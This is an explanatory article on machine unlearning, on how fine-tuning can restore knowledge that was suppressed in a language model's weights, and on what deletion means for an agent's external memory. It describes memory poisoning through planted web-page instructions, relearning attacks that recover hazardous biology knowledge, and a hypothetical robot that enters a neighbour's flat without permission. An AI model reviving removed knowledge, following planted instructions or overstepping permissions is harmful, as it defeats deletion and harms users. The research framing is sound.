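# What the relearning problem in machine unlearning implies for deleting agent memories

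## How language agents store information, and what deleting it can mean

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as producing text. Given a request, the model calls tools such as a search engine or an ordering system, processes the results and continues until the task is finished. The simplest agents begin every task with no memory of earlier ones. Others keep records of their users and their own earlier work, sometimes for months. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call an agent "always-on" when its behaviour depends on state it accumulated before the current prompt, whether or not the program runs all day.

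Some of those records will have to be deleted because people withdraw things they have said, facts go out of date, and attackers plant false information. Deleting a stored note should be easy because its location in the database is known, but removing what a model learned in training is hard, and researchers have had mixed results after about ten years of work. How much of this difficulty applies to agents depends on where they store information.

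### Where the information sits

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, sorts the memory of language models by location: the model's parameters, its context window, and external storage.

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. What a model can say about chemistry or French grammar without looking anything up comes from its weights. No single weight holds a single fact, so, as Ding and colleagues point out, nobody can delete a fact from a matrix of weights the way they would delete a row from a table. They also describe a few experimental agents that write recent experience into small add-on sets of weights, but the agents relevant here leave the weights unchanged and store what they learn during use elsewhere.

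The context window is the text a model can process at once, including its instructions, the recent conversation, and the results of tool calls. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives a window size of 400,000 to a million tokens for models of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 generations. It also gives reasons not to put a user's whole history in the window. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context, and in the standard architecture the computation required grows with the square of the context's length.

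Underneath the window lies a by-product of the computation. For every token, the model's attention layers (the parts that let one token draw on earlier ones) compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives the output of one attention unit at step $t$ as

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, and $\alpha_{tj}$, which depends on that token's key, sets how strongly token $t$ draws on it. The sum needs the keys and values of every earlier token, and the model has already computed them, so the software stores them and reuses them. This store is the key-value cache. OpenAI's developer documentation explains that its prompt cache holds these numbers and not the tokens themselves, and OpenAI lets developers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. A cache of this kind mostly concerns a running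 session. While the session lasts, though, a sentence that someone has erased from the visible conversation can go on affecting the output if the software keeps computing from the old cache.

Information that must outlast the session goes into external memory, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines as storage outside the model's parameters and state, which the agent can explicitly read from and write to. It may hold raw records of what the user wrote, a model's summaries of those records, and files where the agent keeps plans and reminders. There is usually also a search index made of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a passage of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This lets software find a relevant note even when it shares no words with the question.

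### The memory loop, and one memory over ten days

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, model such a memory as a pipeline with three steps: write, retrieve, respond. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, express much the same loop in symbols. With the retrieval step on a line of its own, it comes to this:

$$E_t = \text{retrieve}(x_t, M_t)$$

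$$y_t = f_\theta(x_t, C_t, E_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \text{update}(M_t, x_t, C_t, y_t)$$

At turn $t$, the user sends a message $x_t$. The retrieval function selects the entries $E_t$ in the memory $M_t$ that are relevant to the message. The model $f$, with weights $\theta$, produces an answer $y_t$ from the message, the recent conversation $C_t$ and the retrieved entries. The update function then revises the memory.

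The weights $\theta$ have no time index because the memory update does not change them. A memory therefore affects behaviour only through retrieval, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states explicitly. Deleting an entry could leave some of its information behind. The answer $y_t$ is one of the inputs to the update, so the agent can store something it derived from an old entry as a new one.

Suppose an assistant handles purchasing for a small firm. On day 3 the user tells it to avoid the supplier Norvik because of a legal dispute. The software stores the message as a dated record and adds an embedding of it to the index.

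On day 5 a scheduled job condenses the week's records into a summary of a few sentences, one of which is about avoiding Norvik. The summary is a separate object with its own embedding. A derived copy is anything produced from a record that still carries the record's information, and this summary is the first one. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu et al., 2026) traces the same path for private facts in general, from a raw interaction into a summary, then into a vector index, a linked document or a user profile.

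On day 7 the user asks for a purchasing plan. The software computes an embedding for the request, compares it with the stored ones and puts the few passages with the closest embeddings into the context window, ahead of the request. These include the day-3 record and the day-5 summary. The model writes a plan that splits the orders between two other suppliers without necessarily mentioning Norvik, and the agent saves it in a notes file.

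On day 10 the user asks the assistant to delete that memory. The software erases the day-3 record's text and embedding and reports success, but the summary and the plan are still there. The model's weights never contained the remark, and any key-value cache from day 3 has presumably expired.

The request was vague, so the software may not have done anything wrong. Xie and colleagues distinguish six types of forget request, including requests to erase a single stated fact, a whole category of information, everything from a certain period, or an unstated conclusion that follows from other stored facts. "Delete that memory" could refer to the dispute, the instruction to avoid Norvik, or both of these and every decision based on them.

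### Why anyone would delete a memory

People usually give privacy as the reason for deleting an agent's memories. A user may have pasted a password by accident, or may withdraw consent for the agent to keep a home address. DeChant (2025) gave an early warning, in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, that agents that record the events they take part in could reveal users' private information to other members of a household, the company that sold the agent, or a government. Ohrimenko adds that an agent with access to outside tools can leak a retained secret when an attacker tricks it into doing so, even if the agent's owner means no harm.

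Other memories must be deleted because they are false or no longer true. Ding and colleagues observe that a stale entry can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired. Planted entries are worse. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that the agent reads during an ordinary task, and the instruction can stay in memory and take effect long afterward. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, regard this as the common case. The user never sees the planted text, and the demand to forget it comes later, from a detector or the system's operator. By then the agent may have incorporated the text into its summaries and plans.

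The third reason is control over what a long-running agent does next. DeChant expects agents to use remembered episodes to build new plans, and gives the example of a household robot that once watched its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When asked to bake cookies, the robot enters the neighbour's flat without permission because it missed that the owner had asked first. An operator who could delete that episode, or add a better one, could steer the agent without retraining it. DeChant thinks an agent's own history is the easiest information to keep from it, because a record of, say, when past safety audits took place exists only in the agent's memory, while general knowledge is all over the internet.

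This works only if memories stay in a form that people can cleanly detach from the rest of the system, and DeChant makes that a design principle. The principle seems sound but hard to follow once an agent starts summarising. The Norvik record was fully detachable on day 3, but by day 7 it had influenced a document about something else.

### Deleting from weights: fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. For each example, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Companies use fine-tuning to give a general model a particular style or skill because it costs far less than training a model from scratch. The same procedure can also make chosen outputs less likely.

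Many methods of machine unlearning do just that. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, without full retraining. Much of the early motivation was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers have often read it as covering models trained on such data, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that this reading is still in dispute. The data whose influence should disappear form the forget set, and what should stay is the retain set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the objective of most such methods, in its simplest form, as

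$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r$$

Here $L_f$ falls as the model performs worse on the forget set, $L_r$ rises as it performs worse on the retain set, and the two $\lambda$ factors set the balance between them. The method adjusts the model's weights until $J$ is low. It is meant to approximate a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

Bogen and colleagues object that the word "unlearning" has come to cover two different goals: removal, after which the information is absent from the model, and suppression, after which the information no longer appears in the outputs but may still be present. A low $J$ doesn't show which was achieved, because $J$ measures what the model produces on the chosen test examples. The difference matters because a little fine-tuning often brings suppressed information back, an effect known as relearning.

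### What "deleted" can mean for an agent

In the plainest sense, a record is deleted when it is gone from storage, so anyone who searches the database for the day-3 entry will not find it. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) call this exact source-record deletion in *AfterDeleteBench*, and their definition doesn't cover anything the agent derived from the record. Ohrimenko allows deleted messages to remain in storage as long as they never enter the model's context again, but applies the same rule to every later message that the model wrote with a deleted message in its context.

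A user who cares about privacy instead wants nobody to be able to recover the information, either by questioning the agent or by reading what it has stored. The day-5 summary alone defeats that goal. Even if all copies are deleted, hints in other conversations may reveal the information. *MemCut* (2026) tested facts that a user had disclosed outright and that other conversations also hinted at. After the disclosure and everything derived from it were deleted, 85–99% of the facts could still be recovered from the hints, only 1.8% of which came from the same session as the disclosure. In the Norvik case, a question about lawyers' fees and an old invoice might be enough to reveal the information.

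The most demanding sense of deletion concerns behaviour. Yao and colleagues require the agent to act from then on like an identical agent that never saw the item. Suppose the software erases both the record and the summary, but the purchasing plan survives. A reader would learn nothing about the dispute from the plan, but the dispute still influences the agent's purchases. The agent goes on ordering from the other two suppliers, whereas one that had never heard of the dispute might well have bought from Norvik.

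These senses are not ordered from weak to strong. An agent could match its twin while a backup that it never reads still holds the day-3 record. If newspapers covered the dispute, the twin could find it with a web search, so an agent that behaves just like the twin could too. Instructing the agent never to mention Norvik would achieve none of the three, even if it always complied. Which sense is needed depends on the reason for deleting. Deleting a leaked password requires the second, deleting a planted instruction requires the third, and the steering that DeChant has in mind is hardly worth attempting without the third.

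There is a decent case for expecting agents' external memory to avoid the failure known from weights, where information seems to be gone and then returns. An external record has an address, and *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates external stores as the best kind of memory for tracing where an item came from and logging its deletion, and weights and caches as the worst. But the loop feeds an agent's own output back into its memory, so a deleted remark could return from a summary without any training. To the user on day 11, that would look much the same as relearning. Deciding whether it is the same failure, with the same remedies, takes a closer look at what happens inside the weights when unlearned knowledge comes back.

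## Relearning: how suppressed knowledge returns to a model's weights

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly used fine-tuning to bring back answers that a model had unlearned. It is less clear whether the knowledge had remained in the model's weights, because fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew.

### How the common methods work

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write its objective as

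$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text to forget, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ after $x$ under a model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set $D_f$. Training minimises $L_{GA}$. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the loss can always fall further, and the updates can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. The retain-set term $L_r$ limits this damage, either by continuing ordinary training on the retain set or by penalising predictions that drift from the original model's.

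Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows the damage down. Its loss is

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log r\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent step for each example, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The factor equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it used to be. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it is still about two-thirds when the answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its old value. It drops to 2% at a ratio of $10^{-20}$, which a twenty-token answer reaches once each token is ten times less likely. So the pressure fades, but it acts on the same quantity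 as before, the probability of the output.

Representation misdirection works further inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and passes it to the next layer. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, study methods that push the representations of forget-set text toward a chosen vector, usually a random one, and hold those of other text in place. The loss for one variant is

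$$L = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\left\|h_\theta(x_f) - \left(h_0(x_f) + c\,u\right)\right\|^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\left\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\right\|^2$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the representations at one layer of the changed and the original model, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, $u$ is the fixed vector, $c$ is the size of the push, and the two $\alpha$ factors set the balance. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the forbidden topic comes up. On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, this cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 25.6%, roughly what guessing among four options gives. A general-knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. The procedure had changed parts of just three layers.

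### Why an unlikely answer can still be in the weights

Training on an objective such as $L_{GA}$ can either remove the mechanism that produces the answer or add something that overrides it. Overriding it may well take a smaller change to the weights.

An unusually plain case is the method that Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, published. They freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train a small correction to it:

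$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, with inner dimension $r$, so the correction amounts to about 0.2% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Switching off the correction restores the original model, which the paper counts as a practical benefit. This also means that $W_0$ still holds everything it held before the unlearning.

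Methods that alter the original weights may produce a similar arrangement without anyone designing it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron in a model pushed toward or away from a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. In most of the models they examined, the main change after unlearning was that neurons opposing the answer had gained influence. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the neurons favouring the answer should have lost influence. Later training that happens to disturb the opposing neurons would leave the favouring neurons free to promote the answer again.

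Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a four-layer toy model to recite nine secrets, then edited the weights that stored the associations, which cut the probability of recitation from 0.978 to 0.000084. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden representations as input, to distinguish memorised texts from similar texts the model had not memorised. The probe classified every held-out text correctly. It detects that the model once memorised a text but doesn't reveal the wording, so the result is evidence that a trace remains after the edit, and weaker evidence that anyone could recover the secret.

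### The relearning test

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to find out. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, set out the procedure formally, and with a control added it runs as follows:

1. Collect questions that the original model answers correctly and the unlearned model does not.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on a chosen text, the relearning set.
3. Ask the questions again, and compare the score with those of the original and the unlearned model.
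4. Give a never-exposed control, a matched model that never received the forgotten data, exactly the same fine-tuning and the same questions.

The choice of relearning set changes what the test can show. In a hypothetical variation on the Norvik case, a company trains a model on the purchasing firm's correspondence, including the remark about the legal dispute, and later makes the model unlearn the remark. The test question is why the firm avoids Norvik.

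The tester could fine-tune on the remark itself. Any model would then eventually answer correctly, because the text contains the answer, so only a difference in speed or extent between the unlearned model and the control would point to surviving knowledge. The tester could instead use related text that lacks the answer, such as old delivery notes from Norvik. If the model then mentions a legal dispute, it presumably got this from its weights, unless the notes make the answer easy to guess. The tester could also use unrelated text, such as a book of recipes. Recipes can't teach the model anything about Norvik, but they can restore general language ability that the unlearning damaged.

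Let $A_u$ be the unlearned model's accuracy after the fine-tuning and $A_n$ the control's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The amount of recovered knowledge is then roughly

$$R = A_u - A_n$$

A high $A_u$ alone doesn't show that old knowledge survived unlearning, because it could also come from new teaching or from lucky guesses that the relearning set made easier. $A_n$ reflects only those other two sources.

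Most experiments lack this control because it requires training a second model from scratch without the forget set (the "exact retraining" of the next section). Invented facts make the control more practical. The widely used TOFU benchmark contains questions and answers about fictitious authors, so researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and another on all but the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a comparison for Llama 2, using the forget set itself as the relearning set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to reply "I don't know" regained the answers rapidly, while the retrained model was the most resistant to relearning. This is good evidence that relearning does more than teach the model these facts anew, at least for facts of this kind.

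### The first results, in 2024

Hu and colleagues focused on relearning sets that don't contain the answer. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn 200 TOFU question-answer pairs about ten authors. They then picked one book by each author as the target and fine-tuned the model on other parts of the forget set, with every mention of those books removed. In one test, they gave the models the title of one of an author's famous books and asked for another. The original model answered "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". The relearned model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again, a title it is unlikely to have produced by chance.

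A second experiment used a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter text. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model recovered the name. In both experiments, the forgotten words came back in more than 70% of trials when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and on TOFU, more than 40 steps of relearning made recovery worse.

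Another experiment used public text in place of part of the forget set. Models that had unlearned hazardous biology were fine-tuned on general medical articles. An automated grader's score for one answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after the fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated relearning data from test data more strictly. They split the supposedly forgotten facts into two groups so that nobody could guess the second from the first. An attacker fine-tunes the model on the first group and tests it on the second. This recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning for information that models had learned in pretraining, the long initial training on general text.

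They also found that tests on facts inserted by later fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is a problem for TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious authors that a model learns about only through fine-tuning. Researchers can easily create controls mainly for inserted facts like these, which represent ordinary training data least well. Rupa and Andy reported a compatible result in 2026. They fitted a probe to texts that Pythia-70M, a small language model, had memorised in pretraining, and the probe did not recognise a secret inserted by fine-tuning.

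### What kind of text brings knowledge back

The most striking figures come from Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied gradient ascent for 100 successive deletion requests to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, using scientific abstracts and program code as the forget set. The model's accuracy on that set fell from 78.90% to 0.00%. Brief fine-tuning on the forgotten text brought it back to 78.21%. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt (wording meant to get round a model's restrictions) and five worked examples in the prompt had all left it below 0.1%. They also varied the source and the amount of relearning data:

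| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Training on the forgotten text restores accuracy fastest by a wide margin. But a model that scores 0.00% has stopped working, rather than just forgotten a few documents. Xu and colleagues class this as catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on retained data also collapses. With a slightly lower learning rate (the size of the training steps), accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Much of the recovery in the right-hand column could therefore come from the model regaining its ability to predict text at all. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would presumably score above zero on them, but the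 comparison includes no such model.

The same paper also reports cases of more targeted unlearning, which are less dramatic but more informative. After representation misdirection at a low learning rate, Yi-6B scored 48.9% on the forget set and 58.6% on the retain set. Relearning raised the forget-set score to 79.8%. Measurements of the model's hidden representations also suggest that mild unlearning hardly changes them. Small changes near the output are enough to make an answer improbable.

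Rupa and Andy tested the other extreme, a toy model with a single edited secret. Fine-tuning on the secret restored it in one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited. This speed is weak evidence that the secret survived the edit, because a network this small might learn any sentence in a few steps. Their table lists two steps for the unedited model but has no entry for a model that never learned the secret.

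A companion experiment on the same toy model does have a control, and the knowledge did not return. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned the edited model for fifty steps on background text that never contained the secret. The model's probability of completing the secret stayed below 0.0026, while that of a randomly initialised network stayed below 0.016.

Results for larger models are mixed. Yang and colleagues made two three-billion-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, unlearn facts about celebrities and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 general instruction-following examples. They scored only questions that the models had been getting wrong, on a test where guessing succeeds about a third of the time. Llama recovered 13% to 33% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method, so guessing could account for all of its recovery. Qwen recovered 64% after unlearning by gradient ascent, but that unlearning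 had also cut its accuracy from 75% to 36%, close to guessing, on facts it was supposed to keep. The celebrity facts must have survived in Qwen's weights, since the instruction examples don't contain them, but the unlearning had also damaged the model more broadly, and general training could repair that damage.

Related text restores forgotten information more reliably. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two relearning sets, one whose sentences were structured like the forgotten text and one whose sentences were structured like the test questions. The set resembling the forgotten text restored the information almost completely after about 24 steps, while the other had a much weaker effect. The paper attributes this to shared syntax more than shared topic, and proposes rewording the forget set in many sentence patterns before unlearning. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this kind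 of test, found that every harmless relearning set it tried had some effect, and that the effect was larger when the set overlapped more with the data used for unlearning. The two findings are compatible because texts that overlap heavily tend to share both subject and phrasing.

A short calculation shows how text without the answer can revive it. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on a text $a$ changes the log-probability of another text $b$ by approximately

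$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(b) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how strongly the text's log-probability responds to each weight. The product is large when both texts depend on the same weights in the same direction. If unlearning left intact the weights that produce $b$, training on a text $a$ that uses some of them can make $b$ more likely again. In a model that never learned $b$, training on $a$ has little of this effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds a candidate theory on such products. The theory covers knowledge that a model acquired by fine-tuning but not by pretraining, where Deeb and Roger saw unlearning do worst.

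### Methods built to resist relearning

Several groups have tried to make unlearning more resistant to relearning. Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the growth of the inhibiting neurons, so that the program has to weaken the supporting ones. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, Llama recovered 15% of the remaining facts, compared with 18% after NPO and 68% after plain gradient ascent. With the new method, Qwen recovered 5%, rising to 29% when the attacker had three-tenths of the forget set. All of the new method's figures are below the guessing rate, which is encouraging, but the attacks were small. DareU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget*, also slows relearning on TOFU but still falls short of retraining.

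Xu and colleagues found one combination that produced seemingly permanent forgetting, which updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on that set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning with unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on retained data also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because they left the forgotten text out of the relearning set in these runs. In their main experiments, a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance.

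BLADE shows that a high unlearning score does not guarantee resistance to relearning. On a TOFU test with a one-billion-weight Llama model, it lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.002, compared with 0.166 for a model retrained without those answers. The benchmark's combined score ranks BLADE above the retrained model, 0.808 to 0.655, even though the retrained model never saw the data. Because BLADE makes the answers less likely than they are for a model that never learned them, the result suggests that it is suppressing the answers rather than erasing them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the original forget data weakens their method, and suspect that training stops as soon as the outputs look right, with no margin of safety. Dang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, similarly acknowledge that their versions of representation misdirection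 may not truly erase knowledge.

### Distillation and filtering

Another approach, distillation, moves the wanted behaviour into different weights by training a student model to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher model. If the teacher has unlearned something, the student never receives training that would build the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights.

The result of training a student to imitate a teacher depends on the student's starting weights. Rupa and Andy trained a model that had memorised nine secrets to imitate a teacher that had never memorised them. The student came to behave almost exactly like the teacher, and its probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.000026. But its hidden representations largely kept their old structure. A probe of them could still distinguish memorised texts from others with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% for the teacher.

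In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate one that never had the unwanted knowledge soon regained that knowledge when fine-tuned. Their remedy was to start the imitating model from random weights. A version that needs less computation adds enough noise to a copy of the unlearned model to damage what it stores, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the copy more resistant to relearning but takes more computation to repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. Few companies would run that much computation for each deletion request.

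Filtering avoids the problem by keeping the data out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from a pretraining corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards applied after training. The authors observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The study supports the view that relearning recovers suppressed knowledge, since the filtered models had none to recover and learned the subject slowly.

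As of late 2026, the best-supported protection against relearning is still to train without the data. Among methods applied after training, distillation into fresh or heavily noised weights comes closest. Methods that adjust an existing model have become more selective and somewhat slower to reverse. Filtering the training data requires developers to know beforehand what they will want removed, so it can't help a user who changes their mind on day 10. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could also still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it, which matters for any model with a memory outside its weights.

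## Exact and approximate deletion, in weights and in memory

Retraining without the unwanted data protects best against relearning, and researchers also use it to define successful deletion. The same definition applies to an agent's memory, where meeting it can take one database command or require rerunning a week's work, depending on how the agent uses that memory.

### Matching a system that never had the data

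*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) defines unlearning as complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a retrained one for every possible input. But the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. Cao and Yang therefore accept a match with any model that retraining could produce.

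Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, compared whole distributions instead. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $U$ the deletion procedure. Their definition, written here for a set of examples and not just one, calls $U$ exact if

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f)$$

The sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution, so any given model is as likely to result from deletion as from retraining without the forget set. Retraining from scratch trivially meets this definition, so Ginart and colleagues treat exact deletion as a problem of computational efficiency.

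Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ a little. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, express the difference with an error parameter $\epsilon$. For every set $G$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(U(A(D), D, D_f) \in G)}{P(A(D \setminus D_f) \in G)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

Deletion is exact when $\epsilon = 0$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely after deletion than after retraining. A looser version adds a second parameter, $\delta$, which roughly limits the probability that the bound fails.

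Requiring the weights to end up close to those of a retrained model isn't enough, because they can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a regression in which every training example has its own weight, which is non-zero if the example was in the data and zero if it wasn't. A deletion that leaves the weight at 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the non-zero weight still shows that the example was there. Their own method adds a random term to the training loss, large enough to hide whatever a quick correction leaves behind. It works for linear models and reduces accuracy somewhat. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.8% for the method, against 96.2% without the noise.

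Gradient ascent, NPO and representation misdirection are meant to approximate the retrained model, but nobody has proved such an $\epsilon$ for how close they come in a large language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call methods of this kind heuristic, and the relearning results are roughly what one would expect from heuristic methods.

### Cheaper routes to the retrained model

Deleting a training example from some models is easy because they depend on their data only through sums. Suppose 40 of the 100 malicious scripts in a malware detector's training data call a certain function, and the detector uses only this ratio. To delete one of the 40, the software subtracts one from each count and gets 39/99, exactly what a recount would give. Cao and Yang used this method in a malicious JavaScript detector, where unlearning a sample took less than a second, while retraining took more than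 a day.

When a neural network is trained by gradient descent, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so if removing an example changes one step, all later steps may change too. Cao and Yang already recognized this difficulty. An agent that builds on its own earlier notes has much the same problem.

Discrete choices make deletion harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers that fit their weights from sums. The classifiers then label unlabelled images and train on those labels, repeating the process three times. Deleting a single image can change a label, which changes the training data for the next round. Their software records the margin by which each label was chosen and rechecks only those with small margins. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error.

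The classifier got only 49% of a standard test set right with hand-designed image features. Features from a frozen, pretrained network raised its accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then no longer covered the data used to train that network. Similarly, a deletion guarantee for an agent built on a frozen language model would not cover the model's training data.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the computation needed for retraining. They split the training data into separate shards, train one model on each, and have the models vote on the answer. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the software saves a checkpoint of the weights before each new slice. To delete an example, the software returns to the checkpoint saved just before that example's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

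With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion could in the best case run 510 times faster than full retraining. But multiple requests usually fall in several shards, and the measured gains were much smaller. Retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. On ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, it was 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from pretrained models recovered much of the lost accuracy. Sharding guarantees deletion, but a language model trained on a twentieth of its text would presumably be much worse.

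All these methods rely on something stored alongside the model, such as sums, checkpoints or the remaining data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that a deletion procedure sometimes can't work with only the trained model and the forget set.

A learner that returns the smallest number in its dataset produces the model "3" from both {3, 5} and {3, 9}. If the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. A procedure that receives only the model "3" and the request "delete 3" has the same inputs in both cases, so its probability of being right cannot exceed one half in both. For one standard linear classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, Radić and colleagues show that no fixed $\epsilon$ holds across all datasets, unless the procedure also spoils models when there is nothing to delete.

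A model can escape this result by carrying more information about its data than its task requires. In one case from the paper, a model that ordinarily carries 10 bits about its training data would need 200 to support error-free deletion of up to 20 examples. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone is a forget-only method, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must fail on any particular language model, because large models memorise a great deal. Whether a deletion procedure could use that information remains open.

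### When deleting one record is exact

To delete something from an agent, what counts is whatever carries over from one moment to the next. Call it the state

$$S_t = (\theta, M_t, C_t)$$

where $\theta$ and $M_t$ are again the weights and the external memory, and $C_t$ now covers the whole current session, including its key-value cache. The agent's history, meaning everything that reached it from outside, takes the place of the training data. Deleting an item $z$ at time $T$ is exact if

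$$U(S_T, z) \overset{d}{=} S_T^{-z}$$

where $S_T^{-z}$ is the state that the agent would have reached through the same history without $z$. An agent in that state is the never-exposed control. The definition rules out deleting too much as well as too little.

A very plain assistant meets it easily. Suppose the assistant saves each message with its date and embedding, never summarises anything, and starts every session with an empty context window. For each request it retrieves the two closest records. By day 10 it has three, with these similarities to the request "make a purchasing plan":

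| Record | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Day 1: the office closes at six | 0.12 |
| Day 3: avoid Norvik because of a legal dispute | 0.71 |
| Day 8: deliveries go to the back door | 0.45 |

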